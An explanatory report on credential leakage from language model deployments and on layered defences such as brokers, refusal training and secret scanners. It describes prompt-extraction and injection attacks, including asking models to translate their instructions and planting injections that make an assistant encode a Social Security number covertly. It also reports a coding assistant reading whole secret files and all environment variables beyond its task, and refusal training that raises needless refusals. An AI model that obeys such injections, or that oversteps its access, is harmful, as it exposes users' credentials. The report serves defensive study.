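# Layered defences against credential leakage from language model deployments

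## How credentials leak from language model deployments

A language model deployment is a working system built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A company may run one as a customer chatbot, as a coding assistant for its engineers, or as an agent, which is a model that can also call outside programs ("tools"), read their output and choose the next step. To do useful work, the deployment needs access to other systems. For example, a support bot looks up orders in a database, and a coding assistant fetches files from a private code repository. The database and the repository each require a credential, a piece of data that gives its holder access to a system. Credentials include passwords, API keys (strings that identify one program to another) and access tokens (similar strings that usually have a limited purpose or lifetime).

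Language models add a new way for computer systems to leak credentials. A model receives instructions, documents, tool results and secrets as a single run of text, called its context, and anything in the context can appear in its output.

### Why a copy is enough

Most credentials in these systems are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them, without further proof of identity. The term comes from OAuth, the internet standard by which one program obtains limited access to another on a user's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The client puts the token in a header of its web request, and the server grants the request if the token is genuine, unexpired and broad enough for what the client wants. The server does not check who is asking, so it cannot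 distinguish a thief with a copy from the rightful owner. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may notice nothing.

Private keys are a partial exception. An owner signs messages with a private key and never has to send it, but a thief who copies the key file can sign just as well.

Security then depends on keeping the string from anyone unauthorised, so Jones and Hardt require protection in storage and in transport. A stored credential leads to a break-in through three events. Exposure occurs when the credential enters text that the model can read, disclosure when it reaches a person or place it should not, and misuse when someone uses the disclosed credential to gain access. Exposure does not always lead to disclosure, nor disclosure to misuse.

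Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the same chain into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. (They work for Corvic AI, which has its own credential vault to promote, but the chain does not depend on the product.) The finer division shows how exposure multiplies, since a key that a user pastes once into a chat may end up in the conversation history, the logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes. It also shows that misuse can continue well outside the system that leaked the credential, for as long as the credential stays valid.

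### Where a deployment keeps them

The most obvious source of leaked credentials is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before every conversation. Developers sometimes write a key there so that the model can pass it to a tool. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a widely used list of risks. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials and database connection strings out of it. In one of the entry's scenarios, a prompt containing the credentials for a tool leaks, and an attacker uses them for something else.

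Retrieved documents are harder to police, because nobody decides to give the model a secret. Many deployments search a company's files for passages relevant to a question and add them to the context. Those files contain more credentials than their owners think. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, reports in its annual survey *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. Companies often connect these tools to an assistant.

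Tool output is a third place where credentials leak, and probably the least intuitive. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job. Programmers habitually make code print its internal values while debugging. On their own machines this output scrolls past and disappears, but an agent framework captures it and feeds it to the model, so a forgotten debugging line that prints an access token puts the token into the model's context.

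Agents also read and write files. Some keep notes in memory files that carry over from one session to the next, and most have settings files that list the services they may use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies on such settings. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and Google API keys and database connection strings were the most common among those that still worked. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports 2,539 secrets in public copies of the settings file that holds one coding agent's permissions.

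An agent that runs on someone's computer can reach much more than its own files. Chen and colleagues point out that many skills run with all the privileges of the program that hosts them, including access to environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs, often used to store keys). The Shai-Hulud 2 attack, in which poisoned software packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them, made clearer how much such access can expose. When GitGuardian re-scanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines, it found 33,185 distinct secrets, and each one that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of those machines were automated build servers, where no one would have been watching.

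Credentials also leak through logs. Operators record prompts, replies, tool calls and error messages to find faults, and any credential in them stays in the log. This is an old hazard, and Jones and Hardt advised against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are very likely to log the addresses. OWASP's separate list of risks for MCP includes secrets in model memory and protocol logs under its first heading, together with hard-coded credentials and long-lived tokens. When several agents work in a chain, the messages between them create more copies of the credential.

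The last place credentials can leak from is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can memorise passages of its training data, which commonly includes public code, and public code contains a great many live keys. A memorised credential typically belongs to someone with no connection to the deployment, and the operator cannot find it by searching a disk.

### The routes out

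Sometimes a person can obtain credentials just by asking the model a question. Chen and colleagues describe a skill for Google's office software whose code printed both the short-lived access token and the refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. Once the framework had copied that output into the context, a person could retrieve both tokens by asking an ordinary question about the output, without any code-level attack.

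An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the conversation. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these divert the model from its operator's task. The OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes how hidden instructions led the agent Comet to give away a user's one-time password, the kind of code that a bank sends to confirm a login. The entry is a machine-written summary, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often such leaks occur.

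Chen and colleagues have firmer evidence. They ran each suspect skill three times on ordinary tasks and three times with hostile instructions planted in content the skill would process. In these tests, 237 skills leaked in at least one hostile run but in no more than one ordinary run. This seems at odds with their headline finding that 466 of 520 affected skills leak during normal execution. The two figures are easiest to reconcile if reading a hostile web page counts as normal execution, which is reasonable for an agent that browses the web.

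An attacker can also extract a secret piece by piece over many turns. Each reply reveals something small, such as a property of the secret or whether a guess was right. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a random 128-bit key takes about 128 truthful answers, none of which looks like a key. OWASP notes that attackers who keep using a system and watch its replies will almost certainly work out many of the rules in its system prompt, even if the exact wording never appears. Rules are easier to guess than random strings, so this supports the general idea that secrets can be extracted gradually more than it supports the estimate of 128 answers.

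Models can also leak credentials that were never in their context. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which models reproduced secrets they had memorised during training. Keeping the deployment's own files free of secrets does not prevent this. The credential's owner can revoke it, but only if they know it has leaked.

In the remaining route, credentials leak without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a quality assurance engineer who asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for the code-hosting service GitLab, in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file to get the one token. Because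 the model ran at an outside AI company, reading the file sent its contents there. This happened in ten sessions over three weeks.

The assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead, which included more passwords. After that, it wrote that it had leaked secrets and would replace them.

Every step in this incident was a reasonable reading of the instructions. NordLayer, the security company whose monitoring product caught the incident, partly blames the habit of telling assistants to fetch credentials themselves. Exposure and disclosure happened at the same moment, as is usual when an outside company hosts the model and the operator never meant it to have the secret. TechRadar reports no misuse, but the firm had to treat every credential in the file as compromised, though most had nothing to do with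 the task.

### How common it is

The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitHub, the biggest code-hosting site. GitGuardian scanned the 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) made there in 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets written directly into them. That was 34% more than in 2024 and the steepest yearly rise since the series began in 2021, at 11 million. The company's detectors identify keys with a recognisable format by their prefixes, patterns and checksums. For passwords and other strings with no fixed format, a machine-learning classifier uses the surrounding text, and another model filters out strings that only resemble secrets. GitGuardian reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the same improved method, so better detection alone does not explain the trend.

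The count covers secrets in code, whether people or machines wrote it, and does not directly measure what models disclose in their answers. It is still relevant because agents read this code, models train on it, and a growing part of the leakage comes from building AI systems. Of the secrets counted, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81% in a year.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret over the year, against 1.5% of all public commits. These figures need some care because the company's monthly series for Claude Code peaks in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is below the reported yearly average. The monthly trend is easier to trust than the twofold difference between the yearly figures. The Claude Code rate rose to about 2.4 times the human rate in the summer, then fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, level with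 human programmers.

Leaked credentials also often keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Teams put off replacing a credential because doing so can break every program that relies on it, and the delay gives thieves more than enough time to use it.

The study by Chen and colleagues tests conditions closer to those of working agents. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. Using keyword searches and analysis of the text and code, they narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates, which they ran in isolated containers containing fake credentials. Each credential carried a unique marker so that any leak could be traced to its skill. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907 because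 sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the skill's function, and confirmed that the other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Those 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues.

The reviewers attributed the issues in 437 of the 520 skills to developer negligence and those in the other 83 to malice. Debug logging, such as a forgotten print statement, accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the negligent group (73.5%), or about 59% of all 1,708 issues. The paper's abstract gives the 73.5% figure without making clear which group it covers. Another 249 issues were credentials written directly into a skill's files. After developers removed these from 107 original repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

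The 3.1% figure may well be too low, because skills that used none of the expected keywords never reached the sandbox, and the code analysis could not follow a secret from one variable to another. It also covers only one marketplace. Chen and colleagues use "leak" to mean any exposure of a credential to a channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, which includes the model's own context. Under the division into exposure, disclosure and misuse, a printed token is an exposure, and it becomes a disclosure only when someone extracts it or the context is sent somewhere it should not go. Neither GitGuardian nor Chen and colleagues measured how often deployed assistants give working credentials to outsiders.

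### Where safeguards act

Operators can intervene at each of the three stages, and the common safeguards sort fairly well by the stage at which they work.

| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Exposure: the credential enters text the model can read | Credential brokers; removal of secrets from documents and tool output before the model reads them |
| Disclosure: the credential reaches someone or somewhere it should not | Instructions and training to keep secrets; pattern filters; classifiers; activation probes; running counts of how much has leaked |
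| Misuse: someone uses the credential to gain access | Proof of possession; short lifetimes; narrow permissions; cancelling and replacing credentials |

A credential broker is a service outside the model that holds the real credential and attaches it to approved requests, so the model never has it. Pattern filters search text for known key formats. Classifiers are trained programs that predict whether text is an attack or a leak, and an activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input instead of its text. Proof of possession addresses the weakness of bearer credentials by requiring the caller to sign each request with a private key that it never sends, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature.

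A decoy secret is a fake credential that the operator plants to mislead an attacker or to raise an alarm. The alarm can go off when the decoy appears in an answer (disclosure) or when someone tries to log in with it (attempted misuse), so decoys fit under both categories.

Defending one stage leaves the others unprotected. Kenney and colleagues argue that a system can be designed to rule out exposure by keeping all reusable credentials out of the model's context and the agent's environment. But an agent that holds no credentials can still follow an injected instruction to delete files it has permission to delete. No credential leaks in that case, and the remedy is to limit and check what the agent may do.

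Most operators use several of these measures together. Each measure is a layer, and all the layers in one deployment make up its stack. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks or leaks that it fails to stop, so a filter that lets through 10 of 100 leaking answers has a miss rate of 10%. A layer's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs or outputs that it blocks or flags. Even a low false-alarm rate can matter, because harmless traffic is usually far more common than attacks or leaks. At a rate of 1%, a service that gives a million harmless answers a day blocks or flags 10,000 of them.

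A miss rate depends on the set of attacks used to measure it. Testers often use a fixed list, written before anyone knew which defences the attacks would face. An adaptive attacker observes the defences and changes the attack in response, so the miss rate against that attacker can be quite different.

Defence in depth means using several layers of defence because no single layer stops everything. The operator expects each layer to catch some of what the others miss.

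## Telling or training the model to keep a secret

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction telling the model not to disclose credentials. An operator who has put a credential in the system prompt, or who suspects that retrieved files contain one, tells the model never to reveal it and relies on the model to refuse when someone asks. This layer needs no extra software. How often it fails depends on how firmly the model prioritises the operator's instruction over conflicting requests from users or instructions in web pages.

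### How an instruction is meant to hold

Developers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for OpenAI's models in which system messages outrank the application developer's messages, which outrank the user's, and tool output comes last. It defines the rule as a procedure that starts with every possible reply and goes down the ranks, keeping at each rank only the replies that satisfy its instructions. If that would leave no replies, the procedure ignores that rank's instructions. When the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the user's request is ignored and the model should refuse.

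A conventional program can keep instructions separate from data. When a web shop looks up a customer, it can send the database a fixed command with a blank in it and send the customer's name separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a name. A language model has no separate place for the name, because its whole context is one run of text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that the role labels in that text are conventions the model has to learn. It cites research that traces prompt injection to "role confusion", in which a model infers where a text came from by how it sounds instead of by its label. Training can make a refusal more likely, but the model still computes its next word from text that includes the secret.

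Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, compared two ways of protecting certain fields when agents exchange trade data between companies. When the rule was only an instruction in the prompt, the fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software applied the same rule to each tool call, the fields reached the model in none of 105 cases, although values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases tested. An instruction can therefore only make the model less likely to disclose a secret, because it doesn't stop the secret from reaching the model.

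### What training adds, and what it costs

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a high-ranking rule, such as "never output a certain password", and a blank for a lower-ranking message. A second model, without safety training, fills the blank after several attempts to make the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the rule, so the attacks get harder as the defence improves.

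A model could do well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". To prevent this, some tasks state that the password is not confidential and count a refusal as a failure. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% but lowered the average score on the tests for needless refusal from 95.0% to 83.1%. For most operators, the gain in robustness is too small to justify the additional needless refusals.

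Refusal, like any other layer, has a false-alarm rate, which can be high. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave older models 500 scenarios in which they should reveal some information only to a user with the right password. GPT-4o never revealed it to users without the password, but it also failed to reveal it to 16.6% of users who had the password. When the researchers put both kinds of request inside a standard template for overriding rules, GPT-4o still leaked nothing but served only 37.8% of the legitimate users. They also found that reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering, frequently contained the secret. An operator who shows or logs these traces can therefore disclose what the final answer withheld.

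To test the trained GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack it, letting them refine their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded at a given kind of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Per attempt, the rates were 1.5% and 0.4%. The 0.4% rate understates the risk from persistent attackers, who made about 52 attempts per task. The trained model did even better on fixed lists of attacks, scoring at least 99% on a public set of password-extraction prompts and 100% on an internal set of prompt injections.

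Even a very large fixed test can miss a rare failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but a deployment that handles ten billion would produce it about a hundred times. Developers can forecast failures in deployment by scoring how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extrapolating from the highest scores, but the forecast can be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to fail more predictably, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model guards a password.

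### The Nevan study

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran the widest test of refusal, called Nevan, on 363 models. They took the models from OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, and froze the list on 6 October 2026. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form or to confirm or deny guesses. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent that consisted of the coding tool OpenCode running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent could try different approaches and react to refusals. An attack counted as successful only if the exact string appeared in a reply.

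The agent got the string from 296 models, or 81.5% of the list. Another 17 could not be reached by text, so the share was 85.5% of the 346 models it could test. The remaining 50 did not reveal the string. In at least 268 of the 296 successful conversations, the agent sent only one message. The most productive approach was to ask the model to edit or translate its own instructions as a routine task, so that the string appeared in the output. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, usually French, but the agent tried French first, so the count does not show that French works best.

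The 50 models that kept the secret are mostly recent ones from large developers, and half are OpenAI's. Every text model on the list from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 kept it. Ten Claude models leaked it, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Fable did not. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5 kept the secret and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 leaked it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind the attacking agent, also leaked it.

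The gap between the two groups seems real. After the agent ran out of easy successes, the researcher steered it through about 2,700 more conversations, which produced one more leak. Still, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues rightly say only that their attempts failed to break the models that kept the secret, not that those models are secure. A success means only that a model leaked at least once, so it does not give a leak rate per attempt. The 81.5% also gives a little-used role-play model the same weight as a leading one, so it does not estimate the risk in a typical deployment.

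The study undercounted leaks because it excluded partial and encoded ones. But its system prompt called the string a secret code without saying what it opened, and a model might leak the string less often if the prompt called it a database password. The study did not test that.

### Refusals that reveal

A refusal can reveal information about the secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave three models the harmless task of copying a list of random three-character strings, with and without a true fragment of the secret in the list. Without the fragment, all three models copied the list every time. With it, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 times out of 20 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 10 times out of 20, while Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. In some replies, MiMo explained that an item overlapped with confidential information. These refusals confirm that a guessed fragment is correct, although the system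 prompt had expressly forbidden confirming guesses.

With 20 trials per condition, the frequencies are rough, but the difference between 0 refusals in 20 and 8 or 10 in 20 is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear how useful the signal would be to an attacker who knows none of the secret. There are 238,328 possible three-character strings of letters and digits, and a 16-character secret contains at most 14 of them, so nearly all blind guesses would produce no signal. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is among the 50 models that never output the full string.

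### Measuring a partial leak in bits

Researchers measure partial leaks in bits so that they can compare them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the secret is a number from 00 to 99 and every value is equally likely. Identifying it takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Learning that the number is even leaves 50 candidates, which takes 5.64 bits to narrow to one, so that clue reveals one bit. The first digit reveals 3.32 bits, because it leaves ten candidates.

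An unreliable yes-or-no answer carries less than one bit of information. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the answer is right with probability p in either case, it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. An answer that is right half the time carries no information, and one that is right 79% of the time carries about 0.26 bits. An answer that is right only 8.8% of the time carries about 0.57 bits, because anyone who knows how often it is wrong can believe the opposite.

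### Stories that give away a word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and had it write a short story. The same model then read two of its stories, written with different secrets, and picked the one it thought had been written with a given word. Guessing would succeed half the time. Holtzman and West tested seven models on 15 words, with about 420 choices per model.

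Five of the seven models picked the secret word correctly 64% to 79% of the time, even though it never appeared in a story. Llama 4 Maverick did best, at 79.3%. The word leaked through theme and setting. For example, one story with the secret "lighthouse" followed an old man up a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test that allowed up to 20 guesses at the exact word, Claude Opus 4.6 named it in 14 of 30 trials.

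The instruction did help somewhat. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, four models identified the right story at least 97% of the time. Asking for secrecy cut the rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4, but made no difference to Opus. A stronger order, to avoid every theme or image connected with the word, pushed most models well below 50%. GPT-5.4 fell to 8.8%, since its stories strayed so far from the secret that the guesser kept choosing the wrong one. On the measure above, that is more information than Llama's 79.3% carries, though a reader has to know to turn the answer round. The stronger order did make the exact word much harder to name, with successes falling from 45 of 210 trials to 2. (Telling the model to concentrate on a different word moved part of the leak to that word.)

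These results cover only common English words in open-ended writing, with other models as the readers. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. The leak also seems to occur only when the writing model is capable enough. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but the 70-billion version reached 84%.

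### Numbers in harmless output

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) used secrets closer to credentials. They put random numbers of one, two, four or eight digits into the system prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep them private. When asked directly for the number, the models refused in all 160 trials. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers, and trained small models ("decoders") to infer the secret from the replies. They tested the decoders on secrets that were not used in training. Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the replies did contain information about the secrets.

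Decoders recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though for Gemini 0.54 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty remained. The best decoder recovered whole four-digit secrets from Opus 82% of the time, where chance is 0.01%. At eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, against 10% by chance, and the first digits were by far the easiest to recover. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. These are the best results across many prompts and several decoders. Replies to open-ended and multi-turn prompts leaked almost nothing in this test. However, in a separate test with real users' prompts and one-digit secrets, a decoder still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time from replies with every digit removed.

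Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes mainly from the model avoiding the secret. A model that picks two-digit numbers evenly should produce 47 about once in every hundred, so if it never does, the absence suggests that 47 is the secret. Other numbers in the same context left no such trace. This would explain why, for Opus, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long, stern confidentiality policy and only 5% under a one-line request. The comparison probably overstates the effect of wording, because the researchers trained the decoder on only one of the wordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

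### Making the agent send the number

In their last experiment, Fairoze and colleagues deliberately created a channel rather than reading accidental traces. They built personal assistants on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and put a random nine-digit US Social Security number in a memory file, along with up to 256,000 tokens (word fragments) of other material. They then trained a separate model to write prompt injections that make the assistant encode the digits in a countable feature of its replies. They ran 70 trials per model.

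The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus (74%) and 29 of 70 with Gemini (41%). The paper's headline figures, 76.5% and 46.8%, exclude trials in which the attack failed on the first digit. About 350 direct requests to each model failed to reveal any of the number. While working out the encoding, Opus wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials, and Gemini never did. A simple search of the output for the number would therefore have caught nearly all the attacks on Opus but none on Gemini.

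### From words and short numbers to long keys

Neither leakage study tested a long random key, so everything below about keys is inference except the Nevan result. Nevan's 16-character string has about 95 bits of entropy if every letter and digit is equally likely. Even so, 296 models repeated it exactly, so length does not protect a secret that the model copies out.

The accidental leaks probably matter much less for keys. A random key has no theme that could influence a story, although a story might still hint at which service the key belongs to. Avoidance should also be nearly impossible to detect, because a model would never produce a given 128-bit key by chance, so an attacker learns nothing from its absence. A model might avoid fragments of the key, as MiMo and DeepSeek did, but a few bits would be little help to an attacker. The start of a key is also the least useful part to learn,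 since many services begin all their keys with the same public prefix. After a leak of 6 bits, a 128-bit key still has 2¹²² possible values, whereas a four-digit PIN goes from 10,000 possible values to about 156. PINs, one-time codes and weak passwords are therefore the credentials most at risk from this kind of leak.

Deliberate encoding is more worrying because it sends the secret piece by piece and does not depend on guessing, but errors accumulate. If mistakes in the last eight digits were independent, the success rates above would imply about 97% accuracy per digit for Opus and 91% for Gemini. At the same accuracy per character, a 32-character key would come through intact about 34% of the time from Opus and 5% from Gemini. Letters may well be harder to encode than digits, which would lower these figures, but an attacker could raise them by repeating the request and comparing the results.

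## Filters that match known patterns

A filter is ordinary software, separate from the model, that searches a message, file or log entry for credentials and removes or blocks any it finds. It runs whether or not the model followed its instructions. Programmers have long used such software, called secret scanners, to keep keys out of shared code. Most of the published tests include two open-source scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog.

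### From a string to a decision

The simplest test is an exact match. The operator gives the filter a list of the deployment's live credentials, and the filter searches the text for each of them. A long random key almost never causes a false alarm, because the same string is so unlikely to appear by chance. Short credentials cause more false alarms. If the PIN 2026 is on the list, the filter will block every mention of the year. The test also misses any credential that is not on the list, such as a key that a user pastes into the chat.

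Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, can find unlisted keys by their format. This works well for keys because many providers start theirs with a fixed prefix. A rule for an imaginary provider might look for "acme_" followed by exactly 20 letters or digits. It would find every key in that format, including the fake ones in the provider's documentation.

A rule also has to recognise where a key ends, which is easy to get wrong. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from the rules of Mishra's own scanner, put them in ten ordinary settings, such as between quotation marks or in a web address, and also varied their last character. The scanner found more than 99.7% of the keys in every setting, but when a key ended in a hyphen, the right rule fired only 52% of the time. For the email service SendGrid, this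 would mean missing about one key in 64. Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it could otherwise detect when the key was an argument in a function call, because its rules allowed only certain characters to follow a key. Both scanners had passed their own tests, which always put the sample keys in the same kind of place.

Entropy tests look for strings that seem random, whoever issued them. They score a string by how varied its characters are:

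H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over each different character in the string. The made-up key q7Zk2mXv9RtB4nLw has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16. Since log₂ (1/16) is −4, the key scores 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits per character. In the password Butterfly, the letter t has a share of 2/9 and seven other letters have 1/9 each, so the score is (2/9) × 2.17 + (7/9) × 3.17 = 2.95 bits. Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for strings with no known format, so it would flag the key but miss the password.

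The score does not measure how hard a string is to guess. The first 16 letters of the alphabet, in order, also score 4 bits. A string of n characters cannot score above log₂ n, so no password shorter than 12 characters can reach 3.5 bits, even one generated at random.

In *Rare Not Random*, Zachary Rice, the creator of Gitleaks, tested the cutoff on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real code. The cutoff kept 70.4% of the real secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it kept were secrets. Those figures rose to 98.6% and 57.3% when Rice instead measured characters per language-model token. Common words form single long tokens, while random strings break into many short ones (a 24-character sample key made 22 tokens). Rice has built this test into Betterleaks, a successor to Gitleaks. AppSec Santa rightly points out that the benchmark is Rice's own. The new test also does badly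 on passwords made of ordinary words, which look like natural language.

All of these tests compare characters, so the same key written another way can get past them. A filter therefore first normalises the text (converts it to a standard form). Betterleaks, for example, repeatedly decodes base64 (a way of writing any data in 64 printable characters), hexadecimal, the percent-encoding used in web addresses, and Unicode escapes. It also opens compressed archives.

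When a rule matches a credential, the filter can redact the credential or block the whole message. Redaction replaces the credential with a placeholder and lets the rest through, which keeps the deployment working but requires the filter to find exactly where the credential starts and ends. If a chatbot displays its replies word by word, the filter has to hold back enough text to contain a whole key. Otherwise, part of the key will be on the screen before the rule matches.

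### Where the filter sits

A filter on the model's input can prevent exposure by checking what users type, the documents that a search retrieves, and the output of tools. Checking tool output would address the forgotten debugging lines that caused most of the problems Chen and colleagues found in agent skills. A filter on the model's output is meant to prevent disclosure once the credential is already in the context.

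Tool arguments, the values an agent sends to a program, are harder to filter because the agent may have a good reason to send a credential, such as a password to log in to a database. The filter has to consider the destination as well as the string, or it will stop the agent from working. GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security* describes a product that scans tool arguments just before the tool runs and prompts before the model reads them.

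Logs are easier to filter, since nobody needs a working key in a log and a wrong redaction there does little harm. The program that writes the log can redact each entry before saving it. For code, a commit hook can reject a change when a programmer saves it. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, offers hooks for saving and uploading.

### What fixed rules do well

Fixed rules are fast. Rice's entropy calculation took about 4.6 microseconds per string, although matching the regular expressions takes longer. By comparison, the small language model trained to recognise secrets in *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) took about 10 milliseconds.

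These filters are also predictable. In Mishra's comparison of three scanners, each scanner found either all or none of the 40 sample keys of each type. An operator can therefore find a gap by testing, repair it and test again. The second test is worth doing because Mishra's first repair for the hyphen fault made two rules miss keys they had previously found.

A filter does not interpret the conversation, so arguments and injected instructions cannot change whether a given string matches. Repeating the same text does not help an attacker, whereas a persistent attacker can sometimes get past a model's refusal by trying again. But an attacker who finds one form of a key that the filter misses can use it every time.

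### Passwords inside commands

The security company Apiiro tested scanners on files that a coding agent had written. Claude Code asks permission before running most commands, and users can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Claude Code may then save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Claude Code sets the user's computer to leave this file out of uploads, but that setting is not copied with the project, and many copies of the file have ended up on GitHub.

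In early November 2026, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one real secret, with 1,379 different secrets in total. More than a third of those secrets gave direct access to a database. The often-quoted total of 2,539 includes another 1,160 secrets that, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), came from old versions of files, a shared settings file and saved chat transcripts. Secrets seem to build up as users approve more commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files over 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

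Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) describes a separate count by GitGuardian, which, unlike Apiiro, checked whether the secrets still worked. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in everything uploaded in these files since January 2025, including files that people later deleted. Of these credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them.

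Gitleaks flagged 564 of Apiiro's 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, so they missed 50% and 43%. Both scanners missed the same 215 files, or 19%. If their misses were independent, that overlap would be about 21%, so adding the second scanner helped about as much as adding an independent one would. The true miss rates may be higher, because the test leaves out any secret that Apiiro also overlooked.

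Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, says the misses occur because scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, whereas a password typed into a command is often an ordinary word. *What's Your Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of "Butterfly", which could be a password or an insect depending on the sentence around it. This gap is large, since GitGuardian (2025) found that secrets with no standard pattern made up more than half of the leaks it detected.

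Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets, that many good tools did, and that Anthropic was looking into prevention. In Apiiro's test, the two best-known tools together missed almost one in five affected files. Blocking the file by name is more reliable because it does not require recognising a password. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a rule that rejects any upload that adds the file. The rule does not check changes to copies already in a project, so the owner has to remove those first.

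### Why accuracy figures disagree

Researchers usually report a scanner's recall and precision. Recall is the share of real secrets it finds, which is 100% minus its miss rate. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

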